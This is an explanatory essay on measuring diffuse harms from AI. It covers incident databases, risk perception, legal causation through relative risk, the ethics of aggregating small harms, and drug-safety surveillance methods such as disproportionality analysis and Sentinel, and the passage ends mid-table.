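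The incidents included some slow harms. The coders classified 79 incidents as addiction or compulsive use, and in 146 they identified the main failure as overreliance or a misleadingly human-like design. Some of these cases probably became public because a lawsuit or an investigation gave journalists something to report. Jiao and colleagues believe that the databases under-count dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional problems because these rarely produce a reportable event. This inference is reasonable given how the databases work, but the study has no separate measure of such problems among children, so it cannot show how many cases are missing or how many were caused by AI.

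### One incident or a million?

Suppose an update to a chatbot makes a million people slightly more anxious. If an editor records this as one incident, it counts the same as a lawyer filing a document with invented citations. If the editor records it as a million incidents, they far outnumber all the other entries in the database.

The hiring tool from the previous section, which kept about 400 women from getting an interview, shows how much the rules affect the count. AIID's editors could record one incident if a source described a particular employer's use of the tool and traceable decisions. If the source gave only the difference in pass rates, they would record an issue and no incidents. An analyst counting the people harmed would want the figure of 400, even though nobody could name the women.

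Sidhu and colleagues list several related questions that remain unsettled, including when an incident begins and ends and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. It is also unclear how to count failures across separate deployments. If a hundred hospitals use the same faulty scan reader, that could count as one incident, a hundred, or one for each patient with a missed tumour.

Some AI systems produce a large number of incidents. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* introduced the "variant" as a partial solution for AIID. A variant is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident, with similar causes and similar harm. Editors may still create a full incident if treating the event as a variant would hide something important, such as a different place or a different institution's response. They avoid creating a new entry for every post or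 target in a coordinated campaign. These choices are reasonable, but a different team could make others and get a very different total from the same events.

The best unit depends on what the count is for. An engineer repairing a fault needs one record per fault, since one repair may help everyone. A health official measuring the burden needs the number of people affected and how badly each was harmed. One record could serve both if it included an estimate of the number harmed, but Sidhu and colleagues note that this may be hard to assess when someone first files a report, so they suggest making the estimate optional or adding it later.

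Severity scores alone don't solve the problem. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* rates incidents from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") for ten types of harm. If each anxious user had a separate entry, a million entries scored 1 would not show whether the total harm was serious. A purely statistical harm has no separate entries to score, so researchers have to estimate the number of people affected by comparing groups.

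### What the databases are good for

Incident databases can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for. Li and colleagues started with a list of harms from earlier research, then added one they called "overburdening ecosystems" because of the incidents they found. Several magazines had received so many poor AI-generated submissions that their editors closed the online forms. A study that measured only the harms on the original list would have missed this. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) similarly argue for a government-run reporting system because reports from real use can expose risks that pre-release tests do not.

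Individual cases also show how a harm happens. In the court cases, a model invented information and a person failed to check it, so either a more accurate model or a more careful user could have prevented the harm. A rise in faulty filings would not show this. Sometimes one case is enough to justify action. When Alexa suggested that a ten-year-old touch a live plug with a penny, Amazon did not need a comparison group to know that the answer was dangerous.

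The databases can also set a lower bound on how often AI has contributed to harm. If an investigator confirms that AI contributed to 50 separate deaths, at least 50 such deaths have occurred, however many went unreported. The raw number of entries is weaker evidence because it includes unproven allegations, near misses and possibly duplicates. Neither count is a lower bound on net harm, because the databases don't subtract the deaths that AI prevented.

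The true number could be far above the lower bound. Atherton and McGregor expect the archive to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language news. Harm inside private organisations or during routine administration is less likely to appear. They warn that a country or industry with no entries may still have had incidents.

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

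AIID grew from just over 3,000 reports in 2024 to 6,173 by May 2026. This does not mean the number of incidents doubled, because a new report may concern an old event. AIID also encourages more reports by publishing a leaderboard of contributors. The OECD changed its selection method in November 2024 and then began relabelling older entries, so its totals could change without any new incidents.

The children's study found few incidents a year until the mid-2010s, but the number rose sharply from about 2020 and faster still after 2022. AI may have become more dangerous to children over that period, but many more children were also using it, and journalists were paying it much more attention. Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use would correct for the growth in users but not for the extra press attention.

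Shares of the total are no easier to interpret. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts news reports into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes. If privacy accounted for 100 of 1,000 entries one year and 150 of 3,000 the next, its share would halve even though the number of privacy entries rose by half.

A falling count would not be reassuring either. Companies might have fixed the fault, or reporters might have lost interest. A newspaper that covers the first local lawyer to cite an invented case is unlikely to cover the fiftieth.

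## Do people discount diffuse harm by mistake or for good reason?

Newspapers favoured unusual harms long before anyone kept a list of AI incidents. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues counted the deaths a local Oregon newspaper reported in a year. They found 278 homicides and 29 suicides, although suicide killed more Americans than homicide did. The newspaper reported no deaths from diabetes, which killed about 39,000 people a year.

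People who learn about risk this way might underestimate quiet harms, which would be a mistake of fact. Or they might know the numbers but care less about victims they can't picture. But there could also be good reasons to give diffuse harm less weight, and courts and philosophers have tried to identify them.

### Do people misjudge quiet risks?

Lichtenstein and colleagues made 106 pairs from 41 causes of death. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom they considered unusually well informed, which cause in each pair killed more Americans. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose it.

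In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues told 74 people roughly how many Americans died each year from one cause and asked them to estimate the deaths from the other 40. The typical estimate for floods was three to four times too high. For diabetes it was between 18 and 38 times too low, depending on which cause's death toll people had been given.

The researchers found that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, which is partly to be expected when people are unsure and guess towards the middle. Among causes that were about equally common, people also tended to overestimate dramatic ones, such as tornadoes, and underestimate "quiet killers" such as asthma. Warning people about these biases did not help them correct their answers.

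The claim about drama became a standard example in psychology textbooks, but it has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the original data along with two later datasets from Germany and Switzerland. The media over-represented dramatic deaths in all three, but people's judgements showed the same skew only in the 1978 data. The combined data were about seven times more likely if drama made no difference to people's judgements than if it did. Pachur compared how people ranked the causes, so this doesn't rule out large errors in the absolute numbers, like the one for diabetes.

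People seemed to rely mainly on deaths among their friends, relatives and acquaintances. That is a fairly sensible way to judge how common an illness is, but it's little use for finding its cause. Someone who knows several people with the disorder in the invented chatbot example could guess its frequency quite well without knowing that the chatbot had raised it by 5%.

### Do people care less about victims they can't identify?

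In 1987 the American public sent more than $700,000 to "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen into a well in Texas. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested whether people generally give more to one identifiable victim than to many anonymous ones. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to complete an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and short description of a hungry girl, and others had facts about hunger in Africa. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about the girl and $1.17 after reading the facts.

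Half of the participants had first read a short lesson about this inconsistency. In that group, donations for the girl averaged only $1.36, while donations in response to the facts barely changed, at $1.26. The lesson made people more consistent mainly by reducing donations for the girl. Small and colleagues don't claim that either the higher or lower amount was correct, since no one knows the right amount to give a stranger.

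The two letters differed in many ways, so people may have responded to the girl's story rather than to her being a particular person. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, had already tried to separate these two effects. In one of their experiments, people could donate towards a house for a needy family. Some read that the charity had already chosen the family and others that it would do so later, but nobody learned anything about the family. People gave more when the charity had already chosen.

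Later evidence suggests that the effect is tiny or absent. A meta-analysis of 41 results found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and receiving help, and one of its largest experiments, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004. When Maier and colleagues corrected the meta-analysis for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, the average fell to 0.002. They also repeated the experiment with the hungry girl. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that the attempt failed and that identifying the victim explained at most about 0.3% of the variation in people's responses. Feldman, who worked on the replication, calls it conceptual, meaning it tested the same idea with a different procedure. The original result might therefore still hold for cash given in person, but it only weakly supports a general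 law of human sympathy.

The evidence on large numbers is more mixed. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) found that people thought it more beneficial to save a fixed number of lives when fewer people were at risk. If that is right, 10,000 extra cases would seem alarming in a small city but negligible among 100 million users. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original studies with 4,799 people. Both attempts at one study confirmed the effect, but all three attempts at the other found the reverse, with people preferring to save a smaller proportion of those at risk.

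*Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, reported that people help less as the number of victims grows. Feldman lists newer studies that found no such effect, including one in which people donated a larger share when more children needed help. *Empathy for the pain of others* (2024) describes five experiments in which people's empathy depended on how much each person suffered, not on how many people there were. On that account, hearing about 10,000 new patients feels about as bad as hearing about a few, and people have to multiply by the number of patients deliberately.

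The skew in news coverage is therefore much better established than any special indifference to statistical victims, so better information might be enough to change people's minds about AI. Someone who has seen only the twenty deaths linked to the chatbot may never have heard of the 10,000 extra cases.

### Why a court might compensate nobody

Courts often disregard statistical harm even when they have good information about it. In an ordinary injury lawsuit, the person suing must show that the defendant "more likely than not" caused the injury, which means a probability above 50%.

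Relative risk offers a way to estimate that probability. If we pick one patient at random, the chance that this patient is an extra case is the number of extra cases divided by the total. With N users, a baseline rate of B and a relative risk of RR, that gives:

Probability = [N × B × (RR − 1)] ÷ [N × B × RR] = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

For the chatbot, this is 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 4.8%, for each of the 210,000 patients. If the relative risk is the only evidence, none of them can win, even though 10,000 of them would not have fallen ill that year without the chatbot.

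The formula gives 33% for a relative risk of 1.5, 50% for 2, and 67% for 3. Because a relative risk of 2 gives 50%, US courts often look for a doubled risk. An early example involved people who developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, after the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, a legal blog post, quotes the 1982 decision in *Cook v. United States*. The court reasoned that if the vaccine more than doubled the risk during a particular period after the injection, it probably caused any given case that began in that period. Not every court requires doubling. In litigation over radiation from the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, a trial court required it, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2002.

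A strict doubling rule can also make a company pay too much. If the chatbot's relative risk were 2.1, 420,000 users would develop the disorder, and each would have a 52% chance of being an extra case. All 420,000 could win full compensation, although 200,000 would have fallen ill without the chatbot.

One alternative is to pay every patient in proportion to the probability that the chatbot caused their disorder. The legal scholar David Rosenberg argued for this in 1984. Suppose the disorder does $100,000 of damage to each patient. At a relative risk of 1.05, each of the 210,000 patients would receive about $4,760, and the company would pay $1 billion, equal to the damage done by the 10,000 extra cases. The company would then have the right incentive to make the chatbot safer. But most of the money would go to people the chatbot had not harmed, and the 10,000 it had harmed would get less than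 5% of their losses.

The usual rule makes more sense if courts aren't the only institution dealing with the problem. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes Judge Jack Weinstein, who wrote in the 1980s that a government agency may restrict a toxic substance even if it is very unlikely to cause harm, whereas a court must require a probability above 50%. So a regulator could act on the 5% rise without knowing which patients to compensate. A company's record of winning every lawsuit about the disorder would be very weak evidence about whether its chatbot raises the rate.

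### What the formula leaves out

The 4.8% is the chance that a patient is an extra case, which can differ from the chance that the chatbot caused the patient's illness. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (1999), the epidemiologist Sander Greenland calls confusing the two one of the most common errors that expert witnesses make. The error also appears in court precedents and legislation. Greenland and fellow epidemiologist James Robins had been criticising it since the late 1980s.

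Their main objection concerns illnesses that an exposure brings forward. Suppose 1,000 users would have developed a disorder at 60 and the chatbot causes them to develop it at 50. A study that counts cases over a lifetime would find 1,000 either way. The relative risk would be 1 and the formula would give a probability of zero, even though the chatbot took ten healthy years from every patient.

The formula also fails if an exposure prevents some cases. If the chatbot caused 15,000 cases and prevented 5,000, the chance that it caused a given patient's illness would be 15,000 ÷ 210,000, or about 7%. If the relative risk is accurate, 4.8% is a minimum. Robins and Greenland showed that researchers can't calculate the true figure from rates of illness without further assumptions about how the disease develops.

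A third problem is that the formula uses an average. Suppose the entire effect falls on the heaviest 1% of users. Those one million people would have 2,000 cases without the chatbot and 12,000 with it. Their relative risk would be 6, and the probability that the chatbot caused any one patient's case would be 83%. A heavy user could then win in court if someone had studied heavy users separately. All of this assumes that the relative risk reflects the chatbot's effect and not differences between people who use it and people who don't.

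The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for US judges, gives faster onset of disease as an example of when the doubling rule is unreliable. The lawyer who writes the blog Tortini disagrees in *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), arguing that researchers can calculate the relative risk for separate periods after first exposure, which would reveal earlier onset. Another Tortini post dismisses Greenland's objections as speculative and says that the burden of proof stays with the person suing. The manual's fourth edition was released on December 31, 2025, according to the law firm Dechert. Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026) finds that much of that edition's epidemiology chapter comes from the third edition.

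Studying separate periods would help with the example of the 1,000 users, because the cases at 50 would stand out. It would not help much if the chatbot brought each case forward by only a few months. The blog's point about the burden of proof is stronger, since courts need a rule for cases in which nobody knows the answer. But a rule about who loses when the evidence is poor is a bad guide to how much harm has occurred.

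### Can tiny harms add up to a serious wrong?

The law can determine who must pay, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much a very small harm matters. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known argument against ignoring such harms. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, who each have one victim and turn a switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel the effect of any single turn, but by the end is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

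Parfit concludes that each torturer still acts wrongly, because together they inflict great suffering. Someone who looks only at the effects of a single turn would miss this. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that in such cases, not every step can be imperceptible. If the victim moves from comfort to agony, at least one turn must make a difference the victim could report. Kagan's view leads to much the same verdict, since every torturer risks making that turn.

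A chatbot company has less of an excuse than Parfit's torturers because it may cause the whole effect by itself, as when one update makes a million people slightly more anxious. Parfit's argument is more useful when a harm has several sources. For example, if ten AI products each slightly weakened a student's writing, each company could truthfully say that its own product made no visible difference.

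If small harms count, it seems natural to add them together. This view is attractive partly because it treats everyone's suffering equally, but it implies that enough mild headaches are worse than a death. Alastair Norcross defended that conclusion in 1997 by comparing it with speed limits. Lower limits would save some lives, but most of us think a government may allow faster driving because it's more convenient for millions of people.

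T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), by contrast, has an example that suggests people can have good reason to discount diffuse harm. A worker called Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should do it immediately, however many people are watching. In his theory, a principle must be one that no individual could reasonably reject. Each viewer can complain only about missing fifteen minutes of football, and viewers can't combine their complaints into something larger than Jones's.

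Frances Kamm reached a similar view through a different case in *Morality, Mortality* (1993). A rescuer can save either of two people but not both, and saving the second would also let the rescuer cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide who lives. Most people probably share at least one of these intuitions, though defenders of adding up harms would say we find it hard to imagine how bad a billion small losses are.

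Refusing to add up small harms doesn't necessarily help an AI company, because the same reasoning applies to small benefits. Suppose a chatbot saves each of its 100 million users ten minutes a week and seriously injures a hundred people. Scanlon's argument would count against defending the chatbot by the total time it saves, because that defence adds up trivial benefits to outweigh grave harms.

Alex Voorhoeve's 2014 article *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* defends a compromise known as partial aggregation. Smaller harms can together outweigh a greater one, but only if each is serious enough to be relevant to it. Voorhoeve counts a smaller harm as relevant if a person may avoid suffering it themselves instead of saving a stranger from the greater harm. You may refuse to save a stranger's life if doing so would mean losing both your legs, but not if it would give you a headache.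 Enough people losing their legs could therefore outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could.

This fits many people's judgements but makes it difficult to rank several options. Enough broken fingers might outweigh one lost leg, and enough headaches might outweigh one broken finger, but no number of headaches can outweigh a death. Which option is best can then depend on what else is available. Voorhoeve accepts this result, while critics see it as a reason to go back to adding up all harms or none.

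### A small chance of a serious illness

If the disorder is serious, the invented chatbot's 5% rise means that each of the 10,000 extra patients is seriously harmed, so the objection to adding up headaches does not apply. This is easy to confuse with a trivial harm to 100 million people. The case of the million slightly anxious users is different because none of them ends up badly off.

Parfit treats ignoring small chances as a separate mistake from ignoring small effects. It may be reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-million risk that a few people face once, but not one that millions of people face or that people face repeatedly. Both are true of the risks from a popular chatbot.

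A company could reply that each user took a tiny risk in return for a benefit, as people do when they drive to a restaurant. The philosopher Johann Frick defended a version of this reasoning in 2015, using vaccines as an example. He argued that a vaccine that greatly improves every child's chance of survival can be justified to every child, even if doctors know that it will kill a few of them. The justification depends on each child's prospects before the injection, when nobody can tell which children will die.

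For the chatbot, the reply works only if every user's expected benefit is greater than the risk. That might be true if the risk were evenly spread. But if the heaviest 1% of users bear all of it, each of them has an extra 1-in-100 chance of the disorder every year, and everyone else gets the benefits without the risk. The company would then have to justify the chatbot to the heavy users. It also couldn't claim that anyone had accepted the risk unless both it and those users knew about it.

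Judging a policy only by each person's prospects can lead to strange choices. Suppose a company's engineers have time for one repair. They can save a known user who will otherwise certainly die, or they can remove a one-in-a-million risk of death from 20 million users. The known user has by far the strongest individual complaint, but the second repair would save about 20 lives. Someone who chooses the first repair may understand the numbers and have carefully reached a principle that others reject.

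### Does harm matter less if it comes later?

If the disorder takes eight years to develop, people have some good reasons to give future cases less weight than immediate ones. The forecast could be wrong. Doctors might find a cure, and some users will die of something else first. Those who do develop the disorder will be older by then, so they may lose fewer healthy years than if they had fallen ill now.

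All of these reasons concern how much harm will actually occur, and they don't always favour waiting. Having eight years to fix a harm helps a company only if someone notices the problem well before the first diagnoses.

Pure time discounting goes further and gives a harm less weight only because it happens later. At a rate of 3% a year, 10,000 cases in eight years count the same as about 7,900 cases now. Parfit calculated that at 5% a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. In 1928, the economist Frank Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination.

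Some economists defend discounting harm simply because it comes later. William Nordhaus, who studies the cost of climate change, has argued that discount rates should reflect the choices people make when they save and invest, and people tend to prefer benefits sooner. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics used a pure discount rate of only 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity might not survive. The disagreement is partly about whether a government should follow people's impatience when someone else will suffer the harm. Discounting money is less controversial, because a company that sets aside a dollar today can invest it and have more than a dollar for treatment in eight years.

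The choice of rate matters much less for the chatbot than for the climate. Nordhaus has used a pure rate of about 1.5% a year, which would make the 10,000 cases count as about 8,900. An analyst might reasonably make a larger reduction if a cure looked likely, but would have to give evidence for that and avoid counting the possible cure twice by also raising the discount rate.

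## What has drug safety learned about harms that case reports miss?

Drug regulators have spent more than sixty years looking for harms that appear only after a medicine goes on sale. How soon they notice one depends partly on how common the same injury is among people who never took the drug.

### Thalidomide, rofecoxib and diethylstilbestrol

Doctors took four years to recognise the harm thalidomide caused, even though the injury was conspicuous. The German company Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It severely injured about 10,000 babies, many of them born with hands or feet attached close to the body, a defect most doctors never see. In 1961 the obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that nearly 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide had multiple severe abnormalities, when only about 1.5% of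 babies normally have any. The paediatrician Widukind Lenz had separately come to suspect the drug, and Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany that November.

In 1999, Merck launched rofecoxib (Vioxx), an arthritis painkiller that was supposed to cause less stomach bleeding than older drugs. It also raised the risk of a heart attack, but many people with arthritis are old enough to have heart attacks anyway, so few doctors would have blamed the drug.

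The first strong evidence that rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks came in 2000 from Merck's VIGOR trial, which randomly assigned about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, give the heart attack rates as 0.5% with rofecoxib and 0.1% with naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts. The trial had no placebo group, so its result alone could not rule this out, but other data made it unlikely. Observational studies suggest that naproxen cuts the risk of a heart attack by about 14% at most, which would make the rate with rofecoxib about 1.2 times the rate with naproxen, not 5 times. By the end of 2000, the randomised trials of rofecoxib had together recorded 52 heart attacks among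 20,742 patients, with a relative risk of 2.3.

In *COX-2 Inhibitors*, an editorial in a leading medical journal, Drazen (2005) complains that the makers of rofecoxib and similar drugs ran trials of new uses and watched for heart problems along the way, rather than starting a trial mainly to measure the danger to the heart. One of these trials tested whether rofecoxib could stop bowel polyps from returning. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, report that 46 of the 1,287 people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting problem, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on a placebo. After allowing for the time each group spent on treatment, the relative risk was 1.92. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. Three weeks earlier, according to *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*,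 the company had faxed Australian doctors a letter to reassure them about the drug's effects on the heart.

*Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the final analysis of the same trial, found that the relative risk had not changed much over time. The harm had at first seemed to begin only after 18 months of treatment, probably because too few heart attacks and strokes occurred in the early months to reveal a difference.

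Medical records also contained evidence of rofecoxib's heart risk. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005) used the records of 1.4 million Californians who took rofecoxib or a similar painkiller between 1999 and 2001. The researchers compared 8,143 people who had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death with similar people who did not. The odds of these events were 59% higher for people taking rofecoxib than for people taking a rival drug, celecoxib. At high doses of rofecoxib, the odds were 3.6 times those for celecoxib, though only ten of the 8,143 people were taking a high dose.

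The researchers estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, using the same formula as for the invented chatbot's extra cases. They took relative risks of 5 for high doses and 2 for standard doses from two Merck trials. With the ratios from their own study, 3.58 and 1.47, the formula would give about 48,000 to 77,000 cases.

Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, mention that rofecoxib may have caused 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. That figure assumes all 80 million users had the same added risk as the patients in the polyp trial. It is probably much too high, because the trial patients took rofecoxib for more than two years on average, while many people take a painkiller for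 only a few weeks.

Most of the known harm from diethylstilbestrol (DES) fell on the patients' children. American doctors prescribed this synthetic oestrogen from about 1940 to prevent miscarriage, and continued after a 1953 trial found that it didn't work. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues described eight young women in Boston with a vaginal cancer that doctors almost never saw at their age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES during pregnancy, while none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group had. The cancers appeared roughly 15 to 22 years after exposure.

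Eight patients were enough to reveal the link to DES because the cancer was so rare. Even among exposed daughters, it affected only about 1 in 1,000. DES also caused infertility, which has many other causes, and researchers took decades longer to measure its full extent. A follow-up study published in 2011 found that 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility, compared with 16% of unexposed women. That is about 180 extra cases of infertility for every case of the cancer.

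### How many reactions do doctors report?

After thalidomide, governments set up systems for spontaneous reports, such as Britain's Yellow Card scheme in 1964. The World Health Organization's database, VigiBase, has collected such reports since 1968 and now receives them from more than 100 countries.

Most bad reactions to drugs go unreported. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that reporting systems miss more than 90% of serious ones. Lack of time is probably part of the reason. The Scientist's *How safe is your medicine cabinet* describes a Boston experiment in which software sent reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) straight from doctors' electronic notes. The 26 clinicians who took part had filed no reports in the previous year, but they filed 217 in five months with the software. The drugs may not have caused all 217 problems, but the clinicians had probably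 seen similar ones the year before.

People reported most heart attacks linked to rofecoxib only after the drug was withdrawn. Patadia and colleagues found that VigiBase received its first such report in late 2003, four years after the launch. The number of reports did not reach the usual threshold for a signal until the last quarter of 2004, just after the withdrawal. About 93% of the 2,422 reports VigiBase eventually received concerned heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal but that people reported later, perhaps because of news coverage or lawsuits.

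Case reports can sometimes reveal a common harm sooner. By the end of 2001, clotting problems already made up an unusually large share of the reports about rofecoxib in France's national database. But Drazen is probably right that spontaneous reports work much better for rare events such as sudden liver failure than for heart attacks and strokes, which matter far more for public health.

### Finding a signal in the reports

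Since regulators don't know how many reactions go unreported, they look for drugs with an unusual mixture of reports. This is called disproportionality analysis. Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 are about a new drug:

| | Liver failure | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 30 of the new drug's 1,000 reports, or 3%, and for 1% of the reports about other drugs.

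Proportional reporting ratio = (30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (990 ÷ 99,000) = 3

Analysts often treat a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if there are at least three reports and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This drug would therefore deserve an investigation.

The table does not show how often the drug causes liver failure, because it leaves out how many people took the drug. If a million people took it and doctors reported one case in ten, the 30 reports represent 300 cases, or 3 in every 10,000 users. If only 10,000 people took it and doctors reported every case, the rate was 30 in every 10,000. Some of these patients might have had liver failure even without the drug.

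The ratio can also change while the amount of harm stays the same. If the drug also gave some people a mild rash and doctors sent in 2,000 reports about it, liver failure would make up 30 of 3,000 reports, or 1%. The signal would disappear even though just as many people had liver failure. Publicity about liver failure could raise the ratio by prompting more reports of it.

A small rise in a common illness is unlikely to produce a signal. If the invented chatbot were a drug and doctors reported every case of the disorder, the 5% increase it caused would give a ratio of only about 1.05.

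### Judging one patient at a time

After a report arrives, an expert may try to decide whether the drug caused the patient's problem. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) describes the main test, which is to stop the drug and see whether the problem goes away ("dechallenge"), then perhaps restart it and see whether the problem returns ("rechallenge"). The expert also considers the patient's other drugs, then places the case in one of six categories: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, not yet classified, or impossible to assess.

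Judging each case report individually works well for a rash that appears two days after the first tablet, fades within a week of stopping the drug and returns when the patient tries it again. It doesn't work for a heart attack, because stopping the drug can't undo it, and no responsible doctor would restart the drug to see whether the patient has another. An expert would probably have called most of the heart attacks among rofecoxib users "possible", since age, smoking or high blood pressure could also explain them. A regulator who read a thousand such reports might see only weak evidence, even if the drug had caused half of the heart attacks.

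### What can testing before release rule out?

Balendran and colleagues note that studies before a drug's approval generally include no more than 3,000 people and often leave out patients who are very young, very old or taking other medicines. A study of that size can easily miss a rare harm even if its participants are typical of the patients who will take the drug.

Suppose that none of the 3,000 has a particular injury. If each person's true risk is p, the chance that n people all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with this result, known as the 95% upper bound, is the value of p for which that chance is 5%. When p is small, this gives a simple rule:

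95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

Even if none of the 3,000 people in a drug trial has a particular injury, the true risk could still be 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 injuries among ten million later users. This estimate comes from the "rule of three", which applies only when nobody has the injury. Some people in a trial will get a common illness whether or not they take the drug, so researchers must compare people who take it with people who don't.

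If 1% of people normally have a heart attack during the trial and the drug raises this to 1.1%, a trial with 1,500 people in each group would expect 15 heart attacks without the drug and 16.5 with it. Researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none, can calculate how many people they need. Here p₁ and p₂ are the risks in the two groups:

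People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting the difference would take about 163,000 people in each group. For the invented chatbot, which raises a yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.21%, it would take about 3.2 million. VIGOR needed only about 8,000 people because the difference between its two groups was large.

Regulators often learn about serious harms late, even with trials and reports. Of the reactions that led to the strongest kind of warning on American drug labels between 1975 and 1999, only half were discovered within seven years of the drug's launch.

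### Searching medical records

An alternative is active surveillance, in which researchers look for harm in medical records without waiting for anyone to suspect it. The FDA launched its Sentinel system in 2008. Maro (2012), in *Postmarket Sequential Database Surveillance of Medical Products*, describes it as a way to find and assess risks that emerge after approval, supplementing the agency's older methods. Insurers and health systems keep their own data in a common format, run the FDA's analyses on it and return mainly summary results. By 2016, according to Patadia and colleagues, the network held data on 178 million people. The European Medicines Agency has a similar network called DARWIN EU. Dimitsaki, Natsiavas and Jaulent, in *Applying AI to Structured Real-World Data for Pharmacovigilance Purposes*, warn that such records often contain gaps and errors, and that privacy rules can make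 them hard to obtain.

Because these records include people who took a drug and stayed well, researchers can calculate rates. Patadia and colleagues did this with old data from seven European databases covering 30 million people. They found a signal for rofecoxib and heart attacks in the third quarter of 2000, four years before VigiBase showed one. The relative risk was 4.5 then and later settled at around 2. The method did not correct for differences between people who took rofecoxib and people who didn't, so some of the early excess may have had other causes. The researchers also estimate that obtaining the data would have taken another six to twelve months.

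One way to deal with such differences is to compare patients with themselves. Moslemzadeh and colleagues studied about 3,200 British rofecoxib users who had had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. About 42% had used the drug in the three months before the event, but they had used it in only 29% of the earlier three-month periods. Because each person is compared with themselves, traits that don't change, such as sex and inherited risk, can't explain the gap. The researchers estimated an 83% increase in risk and could have detected a signal with two years of data. A more conventional comparison between patients would have needed three years, and it gave an overall increase of 18%.

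These self-controlled designs can make a harmless drug look dangerous if more people start taking it each month, because recent use will be higher than past use. This may be one reason the two-year estimate for rofecoxib was almost four times the normal risk. The designs are also better suited to sudden events, such as heart attacks, and to exposures that come and go. Someone who slowly becomes depressed over five years of steady use has no clear "before" to compare with.

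Researchers who monitor a drug also want to check the data repeatedly rather than wait years for an answer. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If they use the usual 5% threshold at each of ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Sequential methods solve this by setting a stricter threshold in advance, so that the total risk over all the checks stays at 5%. American researchers tried one such method on past records from nine health plans. It detected four of five known drug harms, after 13 to 39 months of data, and gave no false alarms for two drugs used as controls.

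The early signals for rofecoxib are less impressive than they look, because the researchers already knew which drug and which illness to study. A system that tested 1,000 drugs against 100 illnesses once each, at the 5% significance level, would produce about 5,000 false alarms even if every drug were safe. Regulators have sometimes blamed harmless drugs. An earlier signal also might not have changed much, since a warning sign had already appeared in the VIGOR trial in 2000, and Merck and many experts explained it away.

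### Applying these methods to AI

In 2021 the medical researcher Peter Embi proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" for similar monitoring of algorithms in health care. Balendran and colleagues worked out what that might involve by adapting five practices from drug safety:

| Practice | For drugs | Proposed for medical AI |
|---|---|---|
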